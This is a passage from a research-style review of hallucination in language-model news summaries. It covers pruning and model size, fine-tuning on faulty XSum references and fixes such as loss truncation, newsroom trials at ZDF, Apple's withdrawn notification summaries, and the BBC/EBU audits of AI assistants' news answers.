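Pruning reduced hallucinations in Llama 2 7B, since a split of 31 to 14 is unlikely to be chance. For Mistral, a split of 12 to 10 shows no real difference, although the pruned version had scored better on every automatic measure. For both models, people more often found that the pruned version's summaries left out important information, repeated themselves and strayed from the article's meaning.

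### Why pruned models may hallucinate less

Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes some of the facts a model has memorised, making it rely more on the article. They tested this by measuring how much wording each summary shared with its article as they removed 10% to 50% of the model's weights. At 50%, the summaries shared more wording with the articles than the unpruned models' summaries did, while their similarity in meaning barely changed. For Mistral, the correlation between shared wording and hallucination risk was as strong as −0.97.

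Copying doesn't fully explain the lower hallucination risk. In the Llama 2 models, shared wording decreased until pruning had removed about 30% of the weights, then increased. Over the same range, the risk ratio for Llama 2 13B pruned with Wanda was already falling, from 0.98 at 10% to 0.90 at 30%. The largest drop, to 0.73 at 50%, came as copying increased.

Copying also makes the automatic results less trustworthy, because the detectors may have given better scores for copying as well as for fewer mistakes. That would explain why Mistral's detector scores improved when people found no improvement.

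A pruned model is very different from a small model trained from the start. After pruning, Llama 2 13B has about 6.5 billion working weights, slightly fewer than Llama 2 7B. But it was trained with all 13 billion, and it keeps its original layers and the connections that pruning did not remove. Llama 2 7B had only 7 billion weights throughout training to store both language skills and factual knowledge.

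The two models also differ in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, where lower is better. Llama 2 13B has a perplexity of 5.71 on a set of Wikipedia articles. Removing half of its weights with SparseGPT raises this to 6.80 if the method can choose any weights and to 8.68 if it must remove two of every four. The intact 7-billion-parameter model has a perplexity of 6.49, so it predicts text better than the pruned 13-billion-parameter model, despite being about the same effective size.

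The pruning study compares each model with a pruned copy of itself, so it doesn't show that smaller models hallucinate less. It suggests that a model can become more faithful by copying more from the article, which makes the summary somewhat worse.

### Where the effect of size flattens

Increasing model size reduces hallucination less as models get larger, even in the family with the clearest human evidence. In RAGTruth, the hallucination rate fell by 32% from Llama 2 7B to 13B, which is slightly less than a doubling in size, and by 28% from 13B to 70B, which is nearly two and a half doublings. That is a reduction of about 35% per doubling in the first step and 13% in the second. Niu and colleagues compressed the 70B model, which may account for part of the difference.

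Other families level off at different sizes. Among the instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, nearly all the gain in human ratings came below 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 stopped improving at about 7 billion when measured with HHEM, but kept improving to somewhere between 14 and 32 billion when measured with FaithJudge, the more accurate method.

Huang and colleagues tested intermediate sizes in 2026 on summaries of several news articles, and gains again slowed in two of three families. Gemma 3's AlignScore rose by 0.030 from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters but by only 0.005 from 4 billion to 12 billion, and then fell. Qwen2.5 gained about 0.05 at each step from 1.5 to 3 to 7 billion, then lost 0.03 at 32 billion. Llama 3 gained 0.057 from 1 billion to 8 billion and another 0.041 from 8 billion to 70 billion, so it had not levelled off.

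The lower scores at the largest model sizes may reflect freer rewriting rather than more hallucination. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries were less similar to the source articles in both wording and meaning than the 7B version's, and the detector may have scored them lower for that reason. Detector errors also shrink the measured gap between two good models, which can make the effect of size seem to level off at a smaller size than it actually does.

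The effect of model size also depends on the length of the source. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on questions about long collections of documents. With 32,000 tokens of text, scores did not rise steadily with size, though the 235-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter one. With 200,000 tokens, the gap was 26 points. A typical news article has around a thousand tokens, so a small model has much less text to process, and extra size may stop helping sooner.

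## Experiments on what fine-tuning teaches a model

Fine-tuning on news summaries teaches a model to write like the journalists who wrote them. Many of those journalists mention facts that the rest of the article leaves out. The model learns to do the same, but it often has to guess facts that the journalist knew. Fine-tuning on a news source can therefore raise or lower hallucination, depending largely on how well the articles support their reference summaries.

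### How a model learns to add facts

In each step of fine-tuning, the model receives an article and assigns a probability to every token of the reference summary, given the article and the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the parameters to make those tokens more probable. For an article *d* and a reference with tokens *s*₁ to *s*_T, it tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σ log P(*s*_t | *d*, *s*₁, …, *s*_{t−1})

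No term in the formula measures whether the article supports a token. Suppose the reference for the bridge story is summary C, "The Humber Bridge, which opened in 1981, will close to lorries on Saturday night." The table gives invented probabilities for four of the summary's words, treating each word as one token.

| Word | In the article? | Probability | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lorries | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
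| Saturday | yes | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| opened | no | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 1981 | no | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The last column is one minus the probability, which is how strongly a training step pushes up the model's raw score for the word. The push is strongest for "opened" and "1981" because they are hard to predict from the article.

One opening date hardly matters, but the same thing happens across thousands of articles. The model can learn from them that summaries often give a bridge's opening date, even though it can't learn the date for every bridge. When it summarizes a story about another bridge, it may make up a plausible date.

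### How many reference summaries are faulty

Several groups have checked how often references contain something the article does not support.

| Dataset | Checked by | References checked | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Maynez and colleagues | 500 | 77% |
| XSum | Tam and colleagues | 500 | about 90% |
| XSum | Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 63% of votes |
| XL-Sum, English | Hasan and colleagues | – | 37% |
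| CNN/DailyMail | Tam and colleagues | 100 | about 30% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 16% of votes |

Rates for the same dataset vary because the checkers used different rules. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked the same word, so 77% is a conservative estimate. Tam and colleagues edited every reference that was not fully consistent, so they may have been stricter than crowd workers giving a quick verdict. But the two groups that checked both XSum and CNN/DailyMail each found XSum's references far worse.

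Much of this happens because BBC stories open with full names and shorten them later. Gilhuly and Shahzad point out that the same happens with acronyms in XL-Sum, that writers add background knowledge, and that some articles are blogs or opinion pieces. Many of the very short articles they excluded were routine police reports or photo stories.

XL-Sum's lower rate is harder to explain, because its summaries also come from the top of BBC pages. Its annotators may have been more lenient about what a reader can infer.

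### The same faults in the models' summaries

Maynez and colleagues also checked summaries that four models trained on XSum generated for the same 500 articles. The table shows the share of summaries with each kind of hallucination. Some had both.

| Summaries by | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% |
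| Transformer without pretraining | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% |
| Transformer with pretraining | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% |
| Journalists (the references) | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% |

The models added outside material slightly less often than the journalists did, which is consistent with learning the habit from the journalists' reference summaries. They misused material from the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, so some of their errors come from misreading the article rather than from faulty references.

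The journalists' additions were presumably true, but more than 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, according to annotators who looked up the claims in the article, on Wikipedia and through Google. The models had learned to include a certain kind of detail without having the information to get it right.

Pretraining on general text helped a little. The two transformers had layers of the same number and size and learned from the same references, but the pretrained one wrote faithful summaries for 26.9% of articles, against 20.7% for the other. The gap is just outside its margin of error of about 5 points. The rates rise to 34.7% and 25.3% if summaries whose additions were true also count as acceptable. The pretrained model's additions seem to have been true more often, and today's models, which have been trained on far more text, would probably do better still.

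In *FEQA* (2020), human annotators found models trained on CNN/DailyMail significantly more faithful than models trained on XSum. The CNN/DailyMail models' errors more often contradicted the article, while the XSum models more often added material that wasn't in it. Two of the XSum models made errors in more than half of their sentences.

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) found the same contrast when they sorted errors by hand. On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of the summaries they examined contained an error, and most of these errors came from shortening or joining sentences. In one summary, two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in hospital after a trip there.

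Each model summarised articles from the dataset it was trained on, so the articles may explain part of the difference. T0 and FLAN-T5, whose training tasks included XSum, did worse than other models at choosing between ready-made summaries, but this too is only a comparison between different models.

A model can also be more faithful than its references. Crowd workers rated CNN/DailyMail's references 0.84 for faithfulness and PEGASUS's summaries 0.97. This may be because these summarisers search for the most probable wording. If 30% of references about bridges give an opening date, a model that has learned this proportion will always leave the date out, and if 70% do, it will always add one. Real summaries are less uniform, but the example suggests that fine-tuned models may drop occasional faults in their references and reproduce habitual ones.

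### Five examples in a prompt

A model can learn to hallucinate from examples in its prompt, without any further training. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum articles and their reference summaries in the prompt, Instruct Davinci's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. The drop of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

CNN/DailyMail provides a control. Adding five examples from that dataset lengthened the prompt similarly, but Davinci's score only fell from 0.99 to 0.98. Prompt length therefore can't explain the drop on XSum, which probably comes from the content of the examples.

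The XSum examples may have been even worse than that dataset's average. To fit them into the prompt, the researchers used articles of 50 to 150 tokens, or very roughly 40 to 110 words. Gilhuly and Shahzad noticed the most unsupported summaries in XL-Sum among articles of about this length. Even at the average rate of 77%, about four of the five references would contain something that was not in the article.

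The examples also raised Davinci's coherence score from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5. PEGASUS fine-tuned on XSum scored 4.73. The five examples made Davinci's summaries more like the fine-tuned model's, with smoother sentences and less reliable facts. An editor who judged the new prompt by how well the summaries read would have thought it an improvement.

### Two very different results for PEGASUS

In one study, people judged PEGASUS's summaries faithful for only 57% of XSum articles, but in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, the hallucination detector HHEM passed 99.9% of its summaries. The two studies almost certainly used different versions of PEGASUS.

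Zhang and colleagues used versions of PEGASUS fine-tuned on each dataset. Xu, Chen and colleagues, who ran the HHEM test, call their model "Pegasus-Large" and mark it as fine-tuned for summarisation. They downloaded their models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Its documentation describes every version of PEGASUS as fine-tuned for summarisation except pegasus-large. The fine-tuned versions start from pegasus-large and can be named after their dataset, as pegasus-xsum is. All the versions have 568 million parameters, so the size listed in the paper does not show which one the researchers used.

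| Version | Articles | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on XSum | XSum | People | 57% faithful |
| Fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | CNN/DailyMail | People | 97% faithful |
| Probably not fine-tuned | Four news collections | HHEM | 99.9% consistent |

The model's behaviour also fits the version without fine-tuning. It often copied sentences, and its consistency hardly varied, at 99.6% on XSum and 100% on the other three collections. PEGASUS first learns to regenerate target sentences removed from a text, but for the large version its developers left 20% of the target sentences in place to encourage copying. Copying an important sentence is therefore a natural response to a complete article.

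The researchers may instead have used the CNN/DailyMail version, which was also trained on reference summaries that copy a lot. In either case, the 99.9% does not apply to the model that people rated at 57%. If the version they used was not fine-tuned, BRIO is the only fine-tuned summariser in that comparison, and the highest score went to a model that had not been trained on any reference summaries.

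### Comparing models that copy equally

A model can score higher by copying more of an article rather than by paraphrasing it better. PEGASUS-large is an extreme case of this general problem. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) developed a way to separate the two causes.

They measured copying by coverage, the share of a summary's words that also occur in the article. They then sorted training examples by the coverage of their reference summaries, split them into four equal groups and fine-tuned a separate copy of BART on each. None of the four models was trained specifically to be faithful, so comparing them shows how faithful an ordinary model is at different levels of copying.

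The researchers avoided XSum because its reference summaries are faulty and CNN/DailyMail because its reference summaries copy so much from the articles. Their news dataset was Gigaword, in which the model writes a headline from the first sentence of a story. Three crowd workers judged each of the headlines for 200 articles.

| References used for training | Coverage of the output | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
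| Quarter that copies least | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Next quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Next quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter that copies most | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Faithfulness rose by 17 points from the quarter with the least copying to the quarter with the most, well beyond the margin of error of about 8 points. Most of the gain came at the lower levels of copying. The pattern was the same for how-to articles from the website wikiHow.

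To compare another model fairly, Ladhak and colleagues take its faithfulness and subtract that of an ordinary model with the same coverage. They call the difference effective faithfulness. For example, a model with 67% coverage falls halfway between the two middle groups, so its faithfulness would have to exceed about 83% to count as an improvement.

Coverage can't distinguish rewording from invention. In the bridge example, summary A is faithful and has 69% coverage (11 of its 16 words occur in the article), while summary C adds the opening date and has 71% (10 of 14). The quarter of the references that copies least probably contains more rewording and more invention. In Gigaword, the model sees only the first sentence of a story, but the headline may also draw on the rest. The model trained on that quarter may therefore score low partly because its references are faulty, and not only because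 rewording is difficult.

Copying probably accounts for only part of Instruct Davinci's 40-point lead over PEGASUS on XSum. On Gigaword, going from the lowest coverage (50%) to the highest (87%) added only 17 points, though copying may have a larger or smaller effect on XSum.

### Changing the training data or the objective

If faulty references teach a model to hallucinate, removing them should make it hallucinate less. In 2020, Kang and Hashimoto proposed a simple way to do this, called loss truncation, which drops the examples with the highest loss during training. Unsupported facts are hard to predict from the article, so loss truncation should tend to drop the references that contain them.

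Loss truncation can't do much when most references are faulty. If 77 in every 100 are faulty and the method drops 30, all of them faulty, then 47 of the remaining 70, or 67%, are still faulty. In practice it will also drop some faithful references, because those that reword the article heavily are hard to predict too.

Goyal and Durrett tried removing individual words instead. They trained a detector on 2,000 of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. It looks at pairs of grammatically linked words, such as "opened" and "1981", and decides whether the article supports the link. They ran it on XSum's references and left the unsupported words out of the loss:

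loss = −Σ *M*_t log P(*s*_t | *d*, *s*₁, …, *s*_{t−1})

Here *M*_t is 0 for an unsupported word and 1 for any other. With a perfect detector, training would not push the model toward "opened" or "1981", and would treat "lorries" and "Saturday" as before. The real detector found about 84% of the unsupported words in a test, but 38% of the words it flagged were supported.

They compared three versions of BART, each trained on 50,000 XSum examples.

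| Training | Sentences flagged by the detector | Judged factual by people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 70.9% | 39.1% |
| Unsupported words left out | 61.4% | 46.5% |

Leaving unsupported words out of training did best on both measures, but the evidence is weaker than these results suggest. The detector that counted the errors had also chosen which words to leave out, so its counts may be biased towards the model trained that way. The human ratings avoid this problem but cover only 50 articles. A sample of that size can have a margin of error of up to 19 points, though having seven ratings per summary and using the same articles for every model make it smaller here.

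The experiment may also understate the benefit of cleaner training, because all three versions started from a BART model already trained on XSum in the usual way. The new training had to correct learned behaviour rather than prevent it. More than half of the judgements still went against the best version, whereas Instruct Davinci, which as far as is known was not fine-tuned on XSum's references, got 97% of votes in its favour on XSum from a different group of raters.

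The method also needs new annotations for each kind of summary. The detector trained on XSum reached a balanced accuracy of 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, not much better than guessing.

Ladhak and colleagues tested both methods on Gigaword and added their own, which changes how the output is chosen instead of how the model is trained. It uses a detector to score the four headlines generated by the models in the previous table, then picks the one that copies least among those that pass. The last two columns below are calculated from straight lines drawn between the results of the four ordinary models.

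| Method | Coverage | Faithful | Ordinary model at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all references | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Unsupported words left out | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Choosing among four headlines | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 points over ordinary training, but it did no better than a model trained only on reference summaries that copy a similar amount from the article. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that such gains come mainly from copying more.

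Their figures support a weaker claim. Among the ordinary models, an increase in coverage from 76.1% to 79.6% corresponds to a gain of only about 0.6 points in faithfulness. Most of the gain came from closing the 3.8-point shortfall of the model trained on all the references. That model copied slightly more than the one trained on the third quarter but was less faithful, perhaps because it had also learned from the references that copy least. With 200 articles, however, gaps of less than about 7 points could be due to chance, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

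Choosing the right output could help more than these gains suggest. When the researchers used human judgements to pick the best of the four headlines, 98% of those picked were faithful, with coverage of only 64%. The 98% is somewhat inflated because the same votes both picked the headlines and scored them. Still, at least one of the four models usually wrote a faithful headline, and the detector often failed to find it.

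Selecting among candidate summaries improved faithfulness less on XSum. For each article, Maynez and colleagues chose from their four models' summaries the one that an entailment model rated most likely to follow from the article. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single model to 31.5%. Training the entailment model on their own annotations raised the share only to 31.7%. All four models were trained on the same references, so for many articles there may have been no faithful summary to choose.

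### When training on the target source helps

Fine-tuning on the target news source can lower hallucination if the model's summaries would otherwise contain more of it than the source's reference summaries, and is likely to raise it if they already contain much less. A base model that can barely summarize can improve the most. On CNN/DailyMail, five examples in the prompt brought the largest base GPT-3 level with Instruct Davinci, and fine-tuning on similar references should teach the task at least as well. An instruction-tuned model that already scores 0.97 can gain at most 3 points, and fine-tuning on references like XSum's could lower its score substantially.

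Training on stories from the same publisher as the test articles seems to matter less than training on good references. In Gilhuly and Shahzad's test, a BART model trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories had the lowest hallucination score on BBC articles. Readers often found fault with the facts in summaries by the BRIO model trained on BBC stories. BART's heavy copying helps explain its result, but training on CNN and Daily Mail references could have caused that copying.

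Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether fine-tuning, examples in the prompt or a plain request works best. A fair test, which none of these experiments ran, would fine-tune a strong instruction-tuned model on reference summaries that people had checked, then compare it with the same model before fine-tuning at an equal level of copying from the article.

The references for such a test need not take much work to prepare. Tam and colleagues had four people check 600 by hand, and a faulty one could usually be corrected by removing or changing a few words. PEGASUS needed only 1,000 training examples to beat the previous best results on six of 12 summarisation datasets. Those results were scored by overlap with the references, so they show that a model can learn a style of summary from few examples, but not how faithful its summaries would be.

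## Newsroom trials and products in use

The German broadcaster ZDF worked with a team at the Technical University of Munich to find out whether a fairly small model could write summaries for its news articles. In *Developing a Small Language Model for News Article Summarization*, Ghonim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on ZDF's own summaries. ZDF editors helped to rate the output, but the ratings cover only the models before fine-tuning, so they don't show what fine-tuning does to a model that already summarises well.

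### Four models at ZDF

The raters scored summaries of 28 articles for faithfulness, relevance and coherence, producing 409 usable reviews. The project's report doesn't state the scale, though scores between 1.5 and 4.1 suggest it ran from 1 to 5. The table shows average faithfulness scores for prompts with zero, one or two example summaries.

| Model | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
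| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.33 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.87 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Teuken 7B | 3.43 | 3.57 | 2.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.08 | 3.58 | 3.74 |
| ZDF's own summaries | 4.09 | – | – |

Each average is based on roughly 30 reviews, so differences of less than about 0.5 could be due to chance. The gap between the two Llama models is at least 1.4 points in every column, so it is almost certainly real. Llama 3.1 8B without examples did as well as ZDF's own summaries.

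Teuken, a model built for European languages, scored lowest with two examples because it can handle only 4,096 tokens at once. When the examples and the article together exceeded that limit, it produced nothing or gibberish.

The researchers cut off every summary at 100 tokens. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B finished only 6% of its summaries. The cut-off may have raised its faithfulness score, since errors in RAGTruth tended to come towards the end of a summary. But Qwen2 finished only 2% and had the lowest score in the table, so the cut-off can't explain the gap between large and small models.

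The two smallest models had looked much better on BBC articles, where the HHEM detector passed more than 90% of their summaries. Part of the difference may come from hallucinations that HHEM missed. The ZDF articles were also in German, which may be harder for such small models.

For fine-tuning, the team cut 248,753 pairs of articles and summaries to 24,072 by removing incomplete entries, very short texts and summaries copied word for word from the article. None of these filters checked whether the article supported the summary.

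They retrained all the weights of the two small models but used a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for the two larger ones. LoRA leaves a matrix of weights *P* unchanged and adds the product of two much narrower matrices:

*P*′ = *P* + *BA*

If *P* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, the smallest the team tried, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number of weights in *P*.

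After fine-tuning, all four models scored higher on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording with ZDF's summaries, but lower on BLEURT, which is trained to predict human ratings. Neither automatic score measures hallucination, and both correlated only weakly with the human ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.16 and 0.20).

The only evidence on hallucination after fine-tuning comes from Ghonim and colleagues' own reading of summaries of ten articles. The fine-tuned small models still hallucinated often, while Llama 3.1 8B rarely did, with or without fine-tuning. The researchers recommended the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B because it was concise and relevant, and ruled out the small models for production. They didn't count errors or include the original small models in this comparison, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made those models hallucinate more or less often.

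### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries combined several alerts on an iPhone into one short text. This text appeared with the news organisation's logo, so readers could easily mistake it for the organisation's own headline.

Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* describes an alert under the BBC's logo that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Another alert said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before he had played it, and a third that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". TapSmart reported that a Washington Post columnist complained in January 2025 that a summary of his paper's alerts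 had got every fact wrong.

The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024, and the following month Apple suspended its AI-generated notification summaries for news and entertainment apps (Silicon UK, *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*). According to Silicon Republic, Apple planned to bring them back in italics, with a warning that the feature was still in testing and a way to switch it off for each app from the lock screen.

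Shortening alerts is in some ways harder than summarising an article. An article usually repeats its main facts, so a model that misreads one sentence may find the right version in another. A headline gives each fact once, and dropping a single word can change its meaning. Without the word "warrant", for example, a headline about an arrest warrant would report an arrest. The model must also fit several stories into a few words while keeping them separate. Given the alerts "Humber Bridge to close to lorries on Saturday" and "Ferry firm may cancel Sunday sailings", it might write "Humber Bridge closed; ferries cancelled", which misreports both stories.

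In *AI Summaries*, the designer Louie Mantia (2025) questioned whether the task was worth doing. He argued that headlines are already short versions of articles, and that shortening them again removes context the publisher thought necessary. He would have shown three truncated headlines instead. Truncated headlines can also mislead, but they add no new claims.

Willison understood that a 3-billion-parameter model running on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, it was about the same size as Llama 3.2 3B, which did well in the HHEM test on complete articles. A larger model might have made the same mistakes with so little text, so the false alerts don't show that this one was too small. They also don't show whether any fine-tuning for summaries helped or hurt.

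Public reports of bad summaries don't give a hallucination rate because they don't include the total number of summaries. Five bad summaries would be 0.5% of 1,000 but only 0.00005% of 10 million. The reports also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed or thought worth sharing. Even a low rate could do a lot of damage. At 10 million news summaries a day, an error rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false ones.

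The GDELT Project's *Hallucination In Summarization* tested an early version of ChatGPT on a television news broadcast. The model summarised the broadcast in stages, revising its summary as it received more of the text. Five of six attempts contained invented stories, including one about a Chinese hypersonic missile. All six used the same broadcast, so the result shows that the problem could recur but not how often it would affect other broadcasts.

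### The BBC's first test of AI assistants

To test ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, the BBC gave them access to its website, asked them questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. BBC journalists then reviewed the answers.

Journalists found significant problems in 51% of AI answers based on news content, and at least some problems in about nine out of ten. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in more than 60% of its answers, followed by Copilot, ChatGPT and then Perplexity, at just above 40% (Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*). These figures cover much more than factual errors, because journalists also marked answers down for faults such as presenting opinion as fact.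 Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors (The Hill, *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries*).

### The larger study in 18 countries

The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a much larger test. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants. The questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", came from real searches. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists evaluated 2,709 of them in 14 languages.

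The journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. 45% of answers had a significant problem in at least one of these areas.

The table shows the share of answers with significant problems. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts. The final column covers only answers that used or referred to the broadcaster's content, and shows how often they reproduced it inaccurately.

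| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Context | Factual accuracy | Broadcaster's content misreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 14% | 12% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 18% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 16% | 13% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall figure but the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Its problem was mostly with sources. 42% of its answers gave no link to a specific page, and 54% credited a source incorrectly or in a way that nobody could check. But Gemini also had the highest rate of minor inaccuracies, and about half of its answers contained a factual problem, major or minor, about the same share as for ChatGPT.

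The accuracy column leaves out direct quotations, which the journalists rated separately. Of 1,053 answers with a quotation, 12% had a significant problem. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks, which turned an acceptable paraphrase into a false quotation.

### Searching, choosing and summarising

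These rates can't be compared with hallucination rates for a supplied article, because an assistant has to find its own sources. It searches for pages, chooses some of them, writes an answer and attaches links. A mistake at any of these steps can spoil the answer:

- Asked about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. Copilot may have summarised that article correctly, but it chose one that was almost 20 years out of date.
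- ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 events but studied only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Here the source was suitable and the summary was wrong.
- Gemini attributed claims about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC. Even if the claims were true, a reader couldn't confirm where they came from.

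Only the second mistake, misreading a page, is clearly a hallucination in the sense used for news summaries. The overall share of inaccurate answers, 17% across the four assistants, doesn't show how common misreading is. If 10% of answers were wrong because they relied on an outdated or unsuitable page, misreading would have to spoil about 8% of the remaining answers to bring the total to 17%. If only 2% were wrong for that reason, misreading would have to spoil about 15% of the rest.

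The last column of the table comes closer to measuring summarisation. The four assistants' scores in it are within two points of one another, with a margin of error of about four points, so Gemini's large disadvantage disappears. This fits its results on supplied articles, where a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the free assistant, had one of the lowest hallucination rates on FaithJudge's news test. But the column counts only errors serious enough to mislead, whereas most summary tests count any unsupported claim, and the assistants' answers often combine several pages.

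The figures are also weak evidence about the effects of model size. The default models in Copilot and Perplexity were not specified, and OpenAI and Google do not disclose the sizes of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each company also uses its own search system and instructions, so an assistant may give better answers for reasons other than its model's quality, size or training.

### How far to trust the journalists' ratings

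The journalists could recognise errors that an ordinary reader, or a detector with only the source text, would miss, because they knew when someone new had taken office or when there had been further developments in a story. Some spent several hours checking a single answer, and a team at each broadcaster reviewed every problem marked as significant. The crowd workers who rated summaries in earlier studies probably did not check as thoroughly.

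The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome. They want more control over how AI companies use their articles, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian publishers suing OpenAI. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, which should have prevented them from favouring one company, but they could still have been strict with all four.

The test differed from ordinary use in ways that could raise or lower the rates. Many broadcasters normally try to block assistants from reading their sites but removed the blocks for the test, which gave the assistants better material than usual. The questions also began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU and BBC suggest that this may have led Gemini to name broadcasters as sources without linking to them.

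The BBC's own results improved between the two rounds. Significant problems of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop well outside the margin of error of about 8 points. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. Some of the improvement may come from easier questions, because the second round's questions were chosen further in advance and fewer concerned developing stories, which are harder for assistants.

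In July 2026, Advanced Television's report on the EBU's campaign, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gave the October 2025 figures. These described old products by then, since ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when the study came out. Newer tests by other groups have looked at different failures. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but lent credibility to conspiracy theories because they failed on context and judgement. A summary checker that checks only for unsupported claims would not flag such an answer.
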